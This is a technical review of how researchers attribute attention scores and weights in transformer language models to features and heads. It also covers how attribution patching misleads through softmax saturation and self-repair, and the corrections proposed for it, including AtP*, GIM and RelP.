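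They tested the proposed role of attention by changing the features and letting the models write. They used only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully. Reversing the end-of-line features in the first line, at five times their normal strength, reduced the share of rhymes to below 20% in every model except the smallest. Boosting the near-end features early in the second line made these models rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Disrupting the attention patterns of the relevant heads also reduced rhyming, though by less. These results support the proposed role, but the feature interventions do not isolate the pattern path, because changing a feature at the end of the first line can also alter the information that the heads carry from there.

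## Attributing attention scores to query and key features

Those graphs lack edges for the queries and keys that determine a head's attention scores. A score is bilinear, so if the residual stream is written as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. Kamath and colleagues decompose scores this way for Claude 3.5 Haiku and connect the result to attribution graphs. The method accounts for scores exactly but for attention weights only in part, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores of all the tokens.

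### Multiplying out the score

Kamath and colleagues train a sparse dictionary on the residual stream at every layer. For a head with its query at position i and a key at position j, this gives

```
x_i = Σ_f a_f · d_f + b + e_i
x_j = Σ_g a_g · d_g + b + e_j
```

Here a_f is the activation of feature f and d_f its decoder vector. The bias b is the same at every position, and e_i and e_j are the errors, the parts that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Putting both lines into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

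```
√d_head · s_ij = Σ_f Σ_g a_f · a_g · (d_f · W_QK · d_gᵀ)
               + Σ_f a_f · (d_f · W_QK · bᵀ)
               + Σ_g a_g · (b · W_QK · d_gᵀ)
               + b · W_QK · bᵀ
               + terms that contain e_i or e_j
```

Each term in the first line pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest. They can also add up all the terms that contain a given feature to get that feature's marginal contribution to the score.

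In an invented example, the query is at a second mention of "Aunt", the key is at "Sally", and the scaled terms are

| Query side | Key side: "is a name" | Key side: "is an aunt" |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 2 | 0 |
| "Aunt" feature | 0 | 3 |

The score is 5. The 3 could come from activations of 1.5 and 2, multiplied by a scaled product of decoder vectors and W_QK equal to 1. The 2 involves no query-side feature, so it raises the score for names whatever the current token is.

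The errors also multiply. If features and bias supplied 90% of the head's input on both the query and key sides, the terms without an error would make up only 81% of the score. In models that normalise the residual stream before computing queries and keys, the feature vectors must first pass through a linearised version of the normalisation, so the method still relies on freezing the normalisation denominators.

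Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) split attention scores into feature pairs in a few case studies in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. In 2025, Kamath and colleagues added a systematic way to find which heads to apply this expansion to.

### Head loadings

A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and most of them contribute nothing to a particular edge in a graph. The head loading of an edge is the part of it that one head carries. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i, one layer later, the loading of head h is

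```
loading_h = a_s · a_t · (d_s · W_OV^h · d_tᵀ) · A^h_ij
```

Suppose both activations are 1 and two heads connect the positions. The first has an attention weight of 0.8 and an OV match of 1.5, so its loading is 1.2. The second has a higher OV match of 2 but an attention weight of only 0.1, so its loading is 0.2. A researcher would therefore look up the first head's score from i to j and read its list of feature pairs.

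This calculation is impractical in graphs built from transcoders. Two transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the edge between them is a sum over every chain of heads that connects them. The number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers, as in Elhage and colleagues' expansion. Cross-layer transcoders do not help, because their features are also far apart.

Dictionaries on the residual stream at every layer solve the problem by adding nodes between layers. Each edge then spans a single layer, so several heads can contribute to it, but it can't pass through a chain of heads. However, the edge also has to cross that layer's MLP. A transcoder would make that step linear, but without one, Kamath and colleagues have to estimate it with gradients, which may be hard to interpret or hold only for that prompt. They also tried two designs that keep transcoders for the MLP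 layers. One adds dictionaries on the attention outputs, and the other replaces each attention layer with features that linear combinations of heads carry between positions. In both designs, reconstruction errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

The attention weight is a factor in the loading, so a head that gives a token almost no attention has a loading close to zero on every edge from that token. A search based on loadings therefore never leads researchers to ask why the head gave the token so little attention.

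### Case studies and interventions

In the "Aunt Sally" text, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the features that promote saying "Sally". Their scores combine a preference for any name with a stronger preference for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, only where they entered the keys of the selected heads. Removing the features made Haiku stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic names for aunts. The edit left the values unchanged, so it acted on these heads only through the pattern path. Hanna and Ameisen's rhyming experiments could not isolate that path.

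The intervention needed about 3–10% of the model's heads. Freezing the attention patterns of the other heads more than halved this number, so Kamath and colleagues suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

Induction also needs an earlier step that marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Another group of heads does this by connecting "Aunt" features on the first "Aunt" to "last token was Aunt" features on "Sally". Their attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. This explains why the heads attend to a title, but not how they choose the nearest of several titles, because the analysis left out position.

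One head can use several feature matches at once. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops after "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". Query-side "Mary" features match key-side features for the token after "Mary", and "name of aunt or uncle" features on the query side match those on the key side. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak. A table of these attributions therefore has rank at least 2, so no single pair of query and key directions can describe the score.

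In the antonym example, Haiku completes the French for *The opposite of "small" is "* with "grand" (large). A limited group of heads turns "small" features into "large" features. Suppressing the query-side "opposite" features made Haiku much less likely to predict "grand" and led it to predict near-synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing key-side "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect. Frozen graphs had shown the change from small to large, but not why these heads acted on this prompt.

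In the multiple-choice question about World War II, the heads that carry "B" to the answer have high scores on tokens with "correct answer" features. Part of the score comes from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Another part appears only when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened these features around option B, and in further trials also injected them around A or C. They regard the resulting changes in Haiku's answer as validating the mechanism. How the model recognises 1945 as correct remains mostly unexplained, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

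### Concordance and discordance heads

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that different heads read from "banana" in the two cases. Concordance heads read from it when the stated colour fits and write features for plausible properties, while discordance heads read from it when the colour does not fit and write features for discordant statements. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the stated one, as one would expect it to.

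The feature pairs explain the switch. A yellow query feature paired with a banana key feature raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while red paired with banana does the opposite. The frozen graph could not show this difference because mostly the same banana features contribute to both answers, and only the heads that carry them change.

To test this account, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and injected a "red" one in the queries of both groups of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind was enough to reverse an answer. The concordance heads had to be changed more to turn a "No" into a "Yes" than the discordance heads did to turn a "Yes" into a "No". This may be because several concordance heads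 each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

The concordance heads also distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. On the "23" token, features for numbers in steps of five raise the heads' attention score on a 5 and lower it on a 6. The heads thus check a property of the sum, and the researchers again found no clear sign that the model first computes the answer.

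These experiments show that feature pairs can lead researchers to mechanisms they had not expected, and that editing the pairs changes the model's behaviour. They cover only a handful of prompts in one model, so they do not establish how often the method succeeds. The heads are named for their roles on these prompts and may do other things elsewhere.

### A score is not a weight

Suppose that the invented head can attend to three tokens. Token A is the aunt's name, with a score of 5. Token B is another name and scores 2, and token C is not a name and scores 0. The last two columns show the weights after removing one of the two terms from every token:

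| Token | "Is a name" | "Is an aunt" | Score | Weight | Without the name term | Without the aunt term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.946 | 0.909 | 0.468 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.468 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.063 |

The name term supplies 40% of A's score, but removing it lowers A's weight by only 0.037 because the term adds the same amount to B's score and so raises A only relative to C. Removing the aunt term halves A's weight and leaves A tied with B.

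A's own terms, 3 and 2, don't show this difference. If the name term were 4 and the aunt term 1, A would still score 5, and the name term would be the larger of the two. But B would then score 4, and A would receive more attention than B only because of the smaller aunt term.

For two tokens, subtracting one list from the other solves the problem, because the logarithm of the ratio of their weights equals the difference between their scores. The name contributes 0 to log(A_A/A_B) and the aunt contributes 3. When a text has hundreds of tokens, however, a researcher has to decide which ones to compare.

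The reason for a high weight can also lie entirely in another token. Suppose B is an aunt's name too, so it gains the same 3, but a feature for names already used lowers its score by 3. All the scores and weights stay the same, and so does A's list. A now gets more weight than B because the feature for used names suppresses B, and only B's list shows this.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain the attention pattern. They can compute the terms for every token, including the negative terms that show inhibition, but they have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter and still have to find them by inspection.

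### Attributing the weight itself

Franco and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each contribution's effect on the attention weight. Their method, ACC++, splits W_QK into pairs of query-side and key-side directions with a singular value decomposition. A candidate signal is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one of these directions. The method then proceeds in three steps:

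1. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the weight with integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input.
2. Remove the signal with the largest contribution and recompute the weight with the full softmax.
3. Repeat until the weight falls below a threshold.

Starting from scores of zero, integrated gradients assign 0.504 of token A's weight in the example to the aunt term and 0.110 to the name term. Up to rounding, these add up to the rise in A's weight from an equal share of 0.333 to 0.946. If the threshold were 0.5, removing the aunt term alone would be enough to bring A's weight below it. The name term still gets some credit because it raises A's weight relative to C's, especially near the start of the path, where C has a third of the attention.

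ACC++ builds a circuit for one prompt by repeating the search on the heads whose signals it has found. Franco and colleagues compared it with an earlier version that approximated attention with a linear function of the scores. Their main test was indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The average circuit shrank from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Many of the components in the older circuits were unnecessary for the attention they were supposed to explain. Including the softmax is not the only reason for the reduction, because the new version also defines its signals more narrowly.

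Interpreting the signals is harder than finding the circuits. A language model wrote a description of each signal, and a judge model tested whether it fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. The descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. In a test with four languages, the models used many of the same heads in each language, but the signals those heads received were often specific to one language, which a list of important heads would not show.

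### Comparing keys that match with keys that don't

Another way to handle competition is to build it into the definition of a feature. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare a query q with a key k⁺ that matches it in some property and a key k⁻ that does not. Over many examples they compute

```
ΔC = E[qᵀ · k⁺] − E[qᵀ · k⁻]
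```

If q and k are row vectors, qᵀ · k is a square matrix containing the product of every query component with every key component. Its diagonal sums to the dot product of q and k, so the diagonal of ΔC sums to the average difference between the matching and non-matching scores before scaling. Whatever both keys share cancels out, so in the example, comparing A with B would remove the name term and leave the aunt term.

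A singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions in which queries and keys encode the property. The property's estimated rank is the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the total squared strength.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single attention heads trained to find the one item in 16 that shared two hidden properties with a query. When the head had enough dimensions for both properties, the method recovered the correct ranks. Exchanging the two properties between the keys of the correct item and another item then moved all the attention to the other item, while exchanging random directions moved much less. When the head had too few dimensions, the properties occupied overlapping directions and the estimates were wrong.

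They then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads in these models attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits or animals. Five categories each had a rank of 1, giving five dimensions in total. Swapping keys within these dimensions moved much, but not all, of the attention to an item from another category, so the heads must also use something else.

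Other heads find the box that contains a given object, such as the jam. They can find it by the order in which the objects appeared, using two or three dimensions, or by the object's identity, using nine or ten. Swapping either set of dimensions between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Lee and colleagues split the scores into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, and saw mistakes that the final weights can hide. In one example, the order part gave some of its score to one wrong box, and the identity part gave some to another.

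The method needs no dictionary and no training, and its categories are single directions that anyone can test. But the researcher has to know which property to look for. When two properties share directions, the portion of the score attributed to each depends on which one the researcher removes first.

### Rules for whole features

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that hold across texts instead of explaining one score at a time. They trained dictionaries on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and described what activates each output feature. In a skip-gram rule, such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", the output feature becomes active if a key-side feature appears anywhere before a query-side feature. To find such rules, they selected 100 key-side features that promote the output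 feature and, for each one, the 100 query-side features with the highest attention scores. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs.

For each of 100 features per head, they tested whether the rules could separate the texts that activated the feature most from random texts in which it was inactive. About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, though results were worse in later layers. The test is fairly easy because it leaves out texts that activate the feature only weakly. One first-layer feature needed little more than a single rule, "If … then".

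Skip-gram rules require only that a matching pair exists, so they don't account for the softmax. Friedman and colleagues therefore also looked for absence rules, which describe distractors. A distractor is a key-side feature that attracts more attention than the expected one but suppresses the output. For example, one feature is active at the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com". If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature's activation falls, so the feature in effect detects web addresses in texts without "twitter".

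Between 5% and 25% of the texts that fitted a skip-gram rule also contained a distractor, and the average activation in these texts was lower. Each copy of a distracting word added to the start of a text, up to four, lowered the activation further. Keys therefore compete measurably even in the first layer. The number of features with a distractor is less clear, because the paper's figures range from over a quarter to a majority. The search was also crude, since it considered only the strongest query and key pair for each feature.

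### Replacing the attention layer

Feature pairs are easier to interpret if each head does only one thing, but many heads do several. Some functions are also spread over more than one head, which researchers call attention superposition. In both cases, one head's scores can be misleading because they also serve other functions.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University, replaces attention heads with smaller units. A layer of these units, called Lorsa, is trained to reproduce the output of an attention layer. Each unit reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to one direction, so its output at a token is a fixed vector multiplied by a single number. That number is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so it can be traced to the tokens that contributed to it.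 In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replaced the 32 heads in each layer, with 128 active on any token.

The queries and keys stayed as large as in the original heads because shrinking them made the reconstruction much worse. Groups of units share query and key weights to save parameters. In Llama, 128 units share one set, so they have identical attention patterns and differ only in what they read and write.

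In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues compared automated descriptions of the units with those of ordinary dictionary features in 24 tests. The units scored significantly higher in six and lower in three. About a quarter of the units drew on several original heads. One unit, which predicts "you" after words that came before "you" earlier in the text, was split almost equally between two heads.

Each unit can also handle a small part of a task. For "36+62=" in Llama, three units together identify the first number, because 36 is the only number that all three respond to. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to final digits from 4 to 6, and a third to final digits from 6 to 8.

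According to OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, the group combined such layers with transcoders in February 2026 to form complete replacement models, in which both attention and MLP layers consist of sparse units. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a public version for Qwen3-1.7B in April in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The graphs include a node for each active attention unit. Users can list the query and key features, singly or in pairs, that contribute most to each node's score (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*).

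This brings attention into the graph, but the explanation is now about the replacement's queries and keys, which He and colleagues found do not simply copy the original ones. A unit could therefore reproduce part of a layer's output while attending to a token for a different reason than the model does. Like those of Kamath and colleagues, the lists also explain attention scores, so they leave out competition between tokens.

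### Following one head across many texts

A feature pair found on one prompt may describe only a small part of what a head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that displays a head's attention on examples from a large body of text and computes the feature pairs for any two tokens the user selects. They used it to study four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The query-key feature pairs clearly explain why one induction head, in a poem, attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. The main pair matches an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break just as an ordinary induction head copies a word, so this head differs only in how it matches.

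An early head has three unrelated functions, one of which is to connect the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. Based on the feature pairs from individual examples, it seemed to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A researcher can therefore infer the wrong general rule from feature pairs that correctly describe every example examined.

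They also returned to a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, although none of its strongest examples were such questions. The head also attends to content that is about to be repeated in dialogues and sentiment classification, and each task activates different features. These features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but W_K maps them close together. A list of features from one prompt would therefore make the head seem much more specialised than it is. Luger and colleagues tentatively conclude that the head has one general function, but they cannot state that function precisely enough to test it.

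The fourth head connects places and people that do not belong together. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a" with a weight of 0.87. The top feature pair is "Ivory Coast" on the query side and "Zambian" on the key side. An earlier head had written the Zambian feature to the "a" position after attending to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08. Replacing it with each of the other 51 African countries gave a median weight of 0.27, so a mismatch of countries explains only part of the original 0.87.

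The researchers also wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and assign them all to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. After subtracting the averages, a country's query vector had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of foreign ones. The foreign city therefore seems to get the most attention mainly because the head suppresses the other four, so its own feature pairs would explain little of the result. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they have so far studied only single pairs of a query and a key, which would hide any rule that depends on competition between keys.

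## Why gradients through attention mislead, and the proposed corrections

Lists of feature pairs are useful only once a researcher knows which heads to examine. The direct way to find those heads is activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from another prompt, reruns the rest of the model and measures the change in output. Each activation needs its own run, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This works if the output responds roughly in proportion to the change, but it often doesn't when the change passes through a softmax.

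### A saturated head

Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 0, and their values are 1 and 0. The first token's weight is 0.99995, and so is the output. The gradient of the output with respect to the first score is

```
0.99995 · 0.000045 · (1 − 0) = 0.000045
```

If a query or key patched in from another prompt lowers the first score to 0, both weights become 0.5 and the output falls by 0.5. Attribution patching multiplies the score change of −10 by the gradient and predicts a fall of 0.00045, which is about 1,100 times too small. A researcher who trusted this estimate would dismiss a query or key that accounts for half of the output.

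The error depends on how saturated the head was to begin with:

| First score before patching | True effect of lowering it to 0 | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.231 | −0.197 |
| 2 | −0.381 | −0.210 |
| 5 | −0.493 | −0.033 |
| 10 | −0.500 | −0.00045 |

The true effect grows down the table, but the estimated effect falls steeply. Ranking heads by estimated effect would therefore put the head that attends most sharply last.

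Patching in the opposite direction overestimates the effect. If the first score starts at 0 and rises to 10, the gradient is 0.25 and the estimated rise is 2.5, five times the true rise. Overestimates are less harmful because researchers usually check the largest estimates with real activation patching, which exposes false positives, while false negatives stay hidden unless they check everything.

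### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, proposed a correction for queries and keys. Ordinary attribution patching treats everything after the patched activation as linear, including the softmax. Their method, AtP*, computes the softmax exactly and treats only what follows as linear. For queries, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the other prompt and save its queries.
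2. Run the model on the original prompt, save its keys and attention weights, and use a backward pass to find the gradient g_k with respect to each weight.
3. Combine each saved query with the original keys to get a new row of weights A′.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by its gradient and add up the results:

```
estimated effect = Σ_k (A′_k − A_k) · g_k
```

In the example, the two weights change by −0.49995 and +0.49995, and their gradients are 1 and 0. The estimate is −0.49995, which is exact because everything after the softmax is linear here.

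Keys are more expensive because each one affects the rows of all later queries. Recomputing every row separately for every key would take work proportional to the cube of the text's length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that a change in one score leaves the ratios between the other weights unchanged. If the score of token j changes by Δs_j, its new weight is

```
A′_j = σ( log(A_j / (1 − A_j)) + Δs_j )
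```

The other weights all shrink or grow by the same factor, so the estimated effect for that row simplifies to

```
(A′_j − A_j) · (g_j − ḡ_rest)
```

where ḡ_rest is again the attention-weighted average of g over the other tokens. The ordinary gradient estimate is A_j · (1 − A_j) · Δs_j · (g_j − ḡ_rest). The correction therefore replaces a first-order estimate of the change in weight with the actual change and leaves the rest alone. Adding up the rows gives the estimate for the key. For all queries and keys together, the correction costs less than two extra forward passes.

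Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching with and without recomputing the softmax on Pythia-12B. Their prompt asked which country Barcelona is in, and they patched in activations from the same prompt about Beijing. They ranked the queries, keys, values and head outputs by true effect and by estimated effect, then compared the rankings. Ordinary attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large effects. Patching these often changed an attention weight substantially, which suggests saturation. Recomputing the softmax removed many of these false negatives and accounted for most of the improvement from AtP*. The comparison shows that saturation hides important components in a real model, but it can't show how often because it used only one pair of prompts.

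The rest of the improvement comes from a second change, which reduces errors caused by cancellation. Suppose an activation raises a logit by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers. If the gradient overstates the second effect by a tenth, the estimated total falls from 0.1 to 0.01. AtP* therefore repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. This requires one backward pass per layer. The change helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellations differ between prompts. For such averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend only the softmax correction for attention, and plain attribution patching for neurons measured after their activation function.

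Even with both changes, AtP* can miss components. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the components with low estimates and use the results to calculate how large a missed effect could be.

### When two tokens can replace each other

AtP* estimates the effect of changing one query or key. Even the true effect is sometimes misleading, as in the attention self-repair that Edin and colleagues describe, where tokens with the same value compensate when one of them loses attention weight.

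With scores of 6, 6 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, the effects are

| Change in scores | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | |
| First score to 0 | 0.998 | −0.001 |
| First and second scores to 0 | 0.667 | −0.332 |

Activation patching would correctly show that neither score matters much by itself. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad of two, an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Stopping only one soldier from firing does not save the prisoner, so testing one soldier at a time suggests that neither is responsible.

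They looked for self-repair among the top 1% of attention weights by importance. They counted a case when a row had at least two tokens with weights above 0.01 and all such tokens had nearly the same g. Every input contained cases, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, changing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of changing each separately. The counts depend on the thresholds, so they show that self-repair is common but don't measure how much it distorts a typical analysis.

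Their correction changes only the backward pass. The bound they proved makes the score gradient small because the tokens with a different g have almost no weight. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 before the softmax gives these tokens more weight. In the example, the scores become 3, 3 and 0, and the third token's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.024. With these flatter weights, the gradient formula gives 0.012 for each of the first two scores instead of 0.0006. Lowering both by 6 then has an estimated effect of −0.142, compared with −0.007 before and a true effect of −0.332. (An exact derivative of the flattened softmax would also divide by 2, giving −0.071.)

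Edin and colleagues chose this rule because it best approximated the joint effect in their experiments. It also raises the gradients of tokens that receive almost no attention, even if no realistic change would make the head attend to them. The rule assumes that a change earlier in the model moves all the interacting scores at once, which Edin and colleagues acknowledge may be false for some inputs.

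### Gradient Interaction Modifications

The temperature change is one of three changes that make up Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). The second holds normalisation denominators constant. The third halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input: queries and keys, attention weights and values, and the two branches of a gated MLP layer.

Halving the gradient prevents double counting. Suppose the input is 3, the query is 4 times the input, and the key is 5 times the input. The score is 12 × 15 = 180, so it would fall by 180 if the input were 0. The gradient times the input predicts a fall of 360 because it counts the score once through the query and once through the key. Halving this gives the correct 180. But if a component feeds only the query, the ordinary gradient is already correct, and halving it makes it wrong. Edin and colleagues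 concede that the rule is too coarse for single components.

They evaluated GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests circuits. A method scores every connection between components, and the benchmark then keeps the best-scoring ones and replaces the others with activations from a contrasting prompt. CPR, the main measure, is the average share of the model's performance that circuits of different sizes recover. GIM was compared with edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies ordinary gradients to connections, and with EAP-IG, which averages gradients at several points between two prompts. The averages cover 11 combinations of model and task:

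| Method | Average CPR |
|---|---|
| GIM | 2.13 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating the inputs | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating the activations | 1.30 |
| EAP | 0.93 |
| Random scores | 0.27 |

A CPR above 1 means that the circuits outperform the full model on the benchmark's measure, which they can do by leaving out components that push the model away from the right answer. A second measure, CMD, penalises any difference from the full model. GIM and EAP-IG perform about equally on CMD, so the results don't show that GIM's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour more closely than EAP-IG's. CMD ranks connections by absolute score, while CPR also uses the sign, so Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at telling helpful connections from harmful ones.

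The benchmark also includes scores from exact activation patching of each connection, for three combinations of model and task. In GPT-2, exact patching slightly beats GIM on indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John (2.30 against 2.24). In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GIM scores much higher than exact patching on the same task (2.02 against 1.21) and on multiple-choice questions (2.47 against 0.85). Measuring each connection's individual effect exactly is therefore not always the best way to choose a circuit, as one would expect if connections often compensate for one another.

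It is less clear that the temperature change deserves the credit. Edin and colleagues removed one modification at a time in a cheaper task, ranking the tokens of a prompt by importance. The scores below measure how much the model's prediction suffers when the top tokens are removed, for yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset:

| Version | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
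| Full GIM | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Without frozen normalisation | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Without halving | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Without higher temperature | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The other datasets mostly show the same pattern, with some exceptions. For Qwen-2.5 3B on a hate-speech dataset, removing the temperature change lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.50. Edin and colleagues conclude that all three modifications contribute, but in most of their results the one that addresses self-repair matters least. They expect the findings to apply to circuits because both tasks use the same gradients.

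### Two ways to propagate relevance

GIM takes two of its modifications from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that distributes a prediction backward over the network's parts. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes its main principle, conservation, under which the contributions in every layer should add up to the logit being explained. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a simple implementation that runs one backward pass with altered rules at the nonlinear functions, attention and normalisation, then multiplies the resulting gradient by the input.

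The rules for attention differ in how they treat the softmax. Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights constant, so relevance reaches earlier tokens only through the value path. In the saturated example, this changes the first score's gradient from 0.000045 to exactly zero, so its true effect stays hidden. Edin and colleagues object that this rule can discard crucial information.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) passes relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys, so it can give credit to tokens that only affect where a head attends. But its rules are still based on local derivatives, so saturation probably weakens the relevance that reaches the queries and keys. GIM's halving rule comes from AttnLRP, which divides relevance equally between the factors of a product.

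In Edin and colleagues' tests on ranking prompt tokens, AttnLRP came close to GIM. For Llama-3.1 8B, AttnLRP scored 0.61 to GIM's 0.60 on BoolQ, and 0.65 to GIM's 0.69 on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. GIM scored higher more often overall. The small gap fits the finding that the temperature change, which AttnLRP doesn't use, adds little.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies relevance propagation to attribution patching. The method still multiplies the change in each activation by a coefficient from one backward pass, but it uses relevance rules to compute that coefficient. It holds constant the attention weights, the normalisation denominators and the factors in activation functions. These are the same stop-gradients that make a whole language model linear, and RelP adds a halving rule for gated MLP layers.

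| Method | Attention weights in the backward pass | Products | Normalisation denominators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Derivative of the softmax | Ordinary product rule | Full derivative |
| AtP* | Exact change for a patched query or key | Ordinary product rule | Full derivative |
| GIM | Derivative at temperature 2 | Halved for attention and gates | Constant |
| RelP | Constant | Halved for gates | Constant |

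Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact activation patching on indirect object identification in eight models. RelP improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, and the researchers suggest that the rules for self-attention need more work.

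RelP holds attention weights constant, yet it improves estimates on a task that depends on attending to the right name. The improvement need not come from the attention rule, because RelP changes several rules at once. Large patches to the residual stream are known to make the linear approximation of normalisation less accurate, and freezing the denominator addresses this. A correlation also depends heavily on the few largest effects. In GPT-2 small, much of the visible improvement is at the first MLP layer, which acts as an extension of the embedding and is handled badly by attribution patching.

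RelP cannot replace AtP* for queries and keys. RelP holds attention weights constant, so the coefficients for queries and keys are zero, and the estimated effect of patching them is also zero.

### Does the error come from further downstream?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, challenge the focus on local nonlinearities such as the softmax. They argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. If M is the output as a function of the patched activation a, and the patch changes a by δ, then

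```
M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder
```

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. H is too large to write out for a real model, but the correction only needs its product with δ. A second backward pass computes that product by differentiating ∇M · δ. In the models timed, the corrected estimate took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

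Because the remainder can be large, Zhang and Wang also offer a version that divides the patch into several steps and applies the correction at each one. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
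| Llama-3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well in the first two rows. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. On factual recall, even five steps leave most of the error. Across all heads, including the many with small effects, one step reduces the median error by 72% to 90%.

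The corrections can change which heads a researcher finds. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 has the seventh-largest effect on the indirect object task. Attribution patching underestimates this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. The one-step correction moves it up to 12th.

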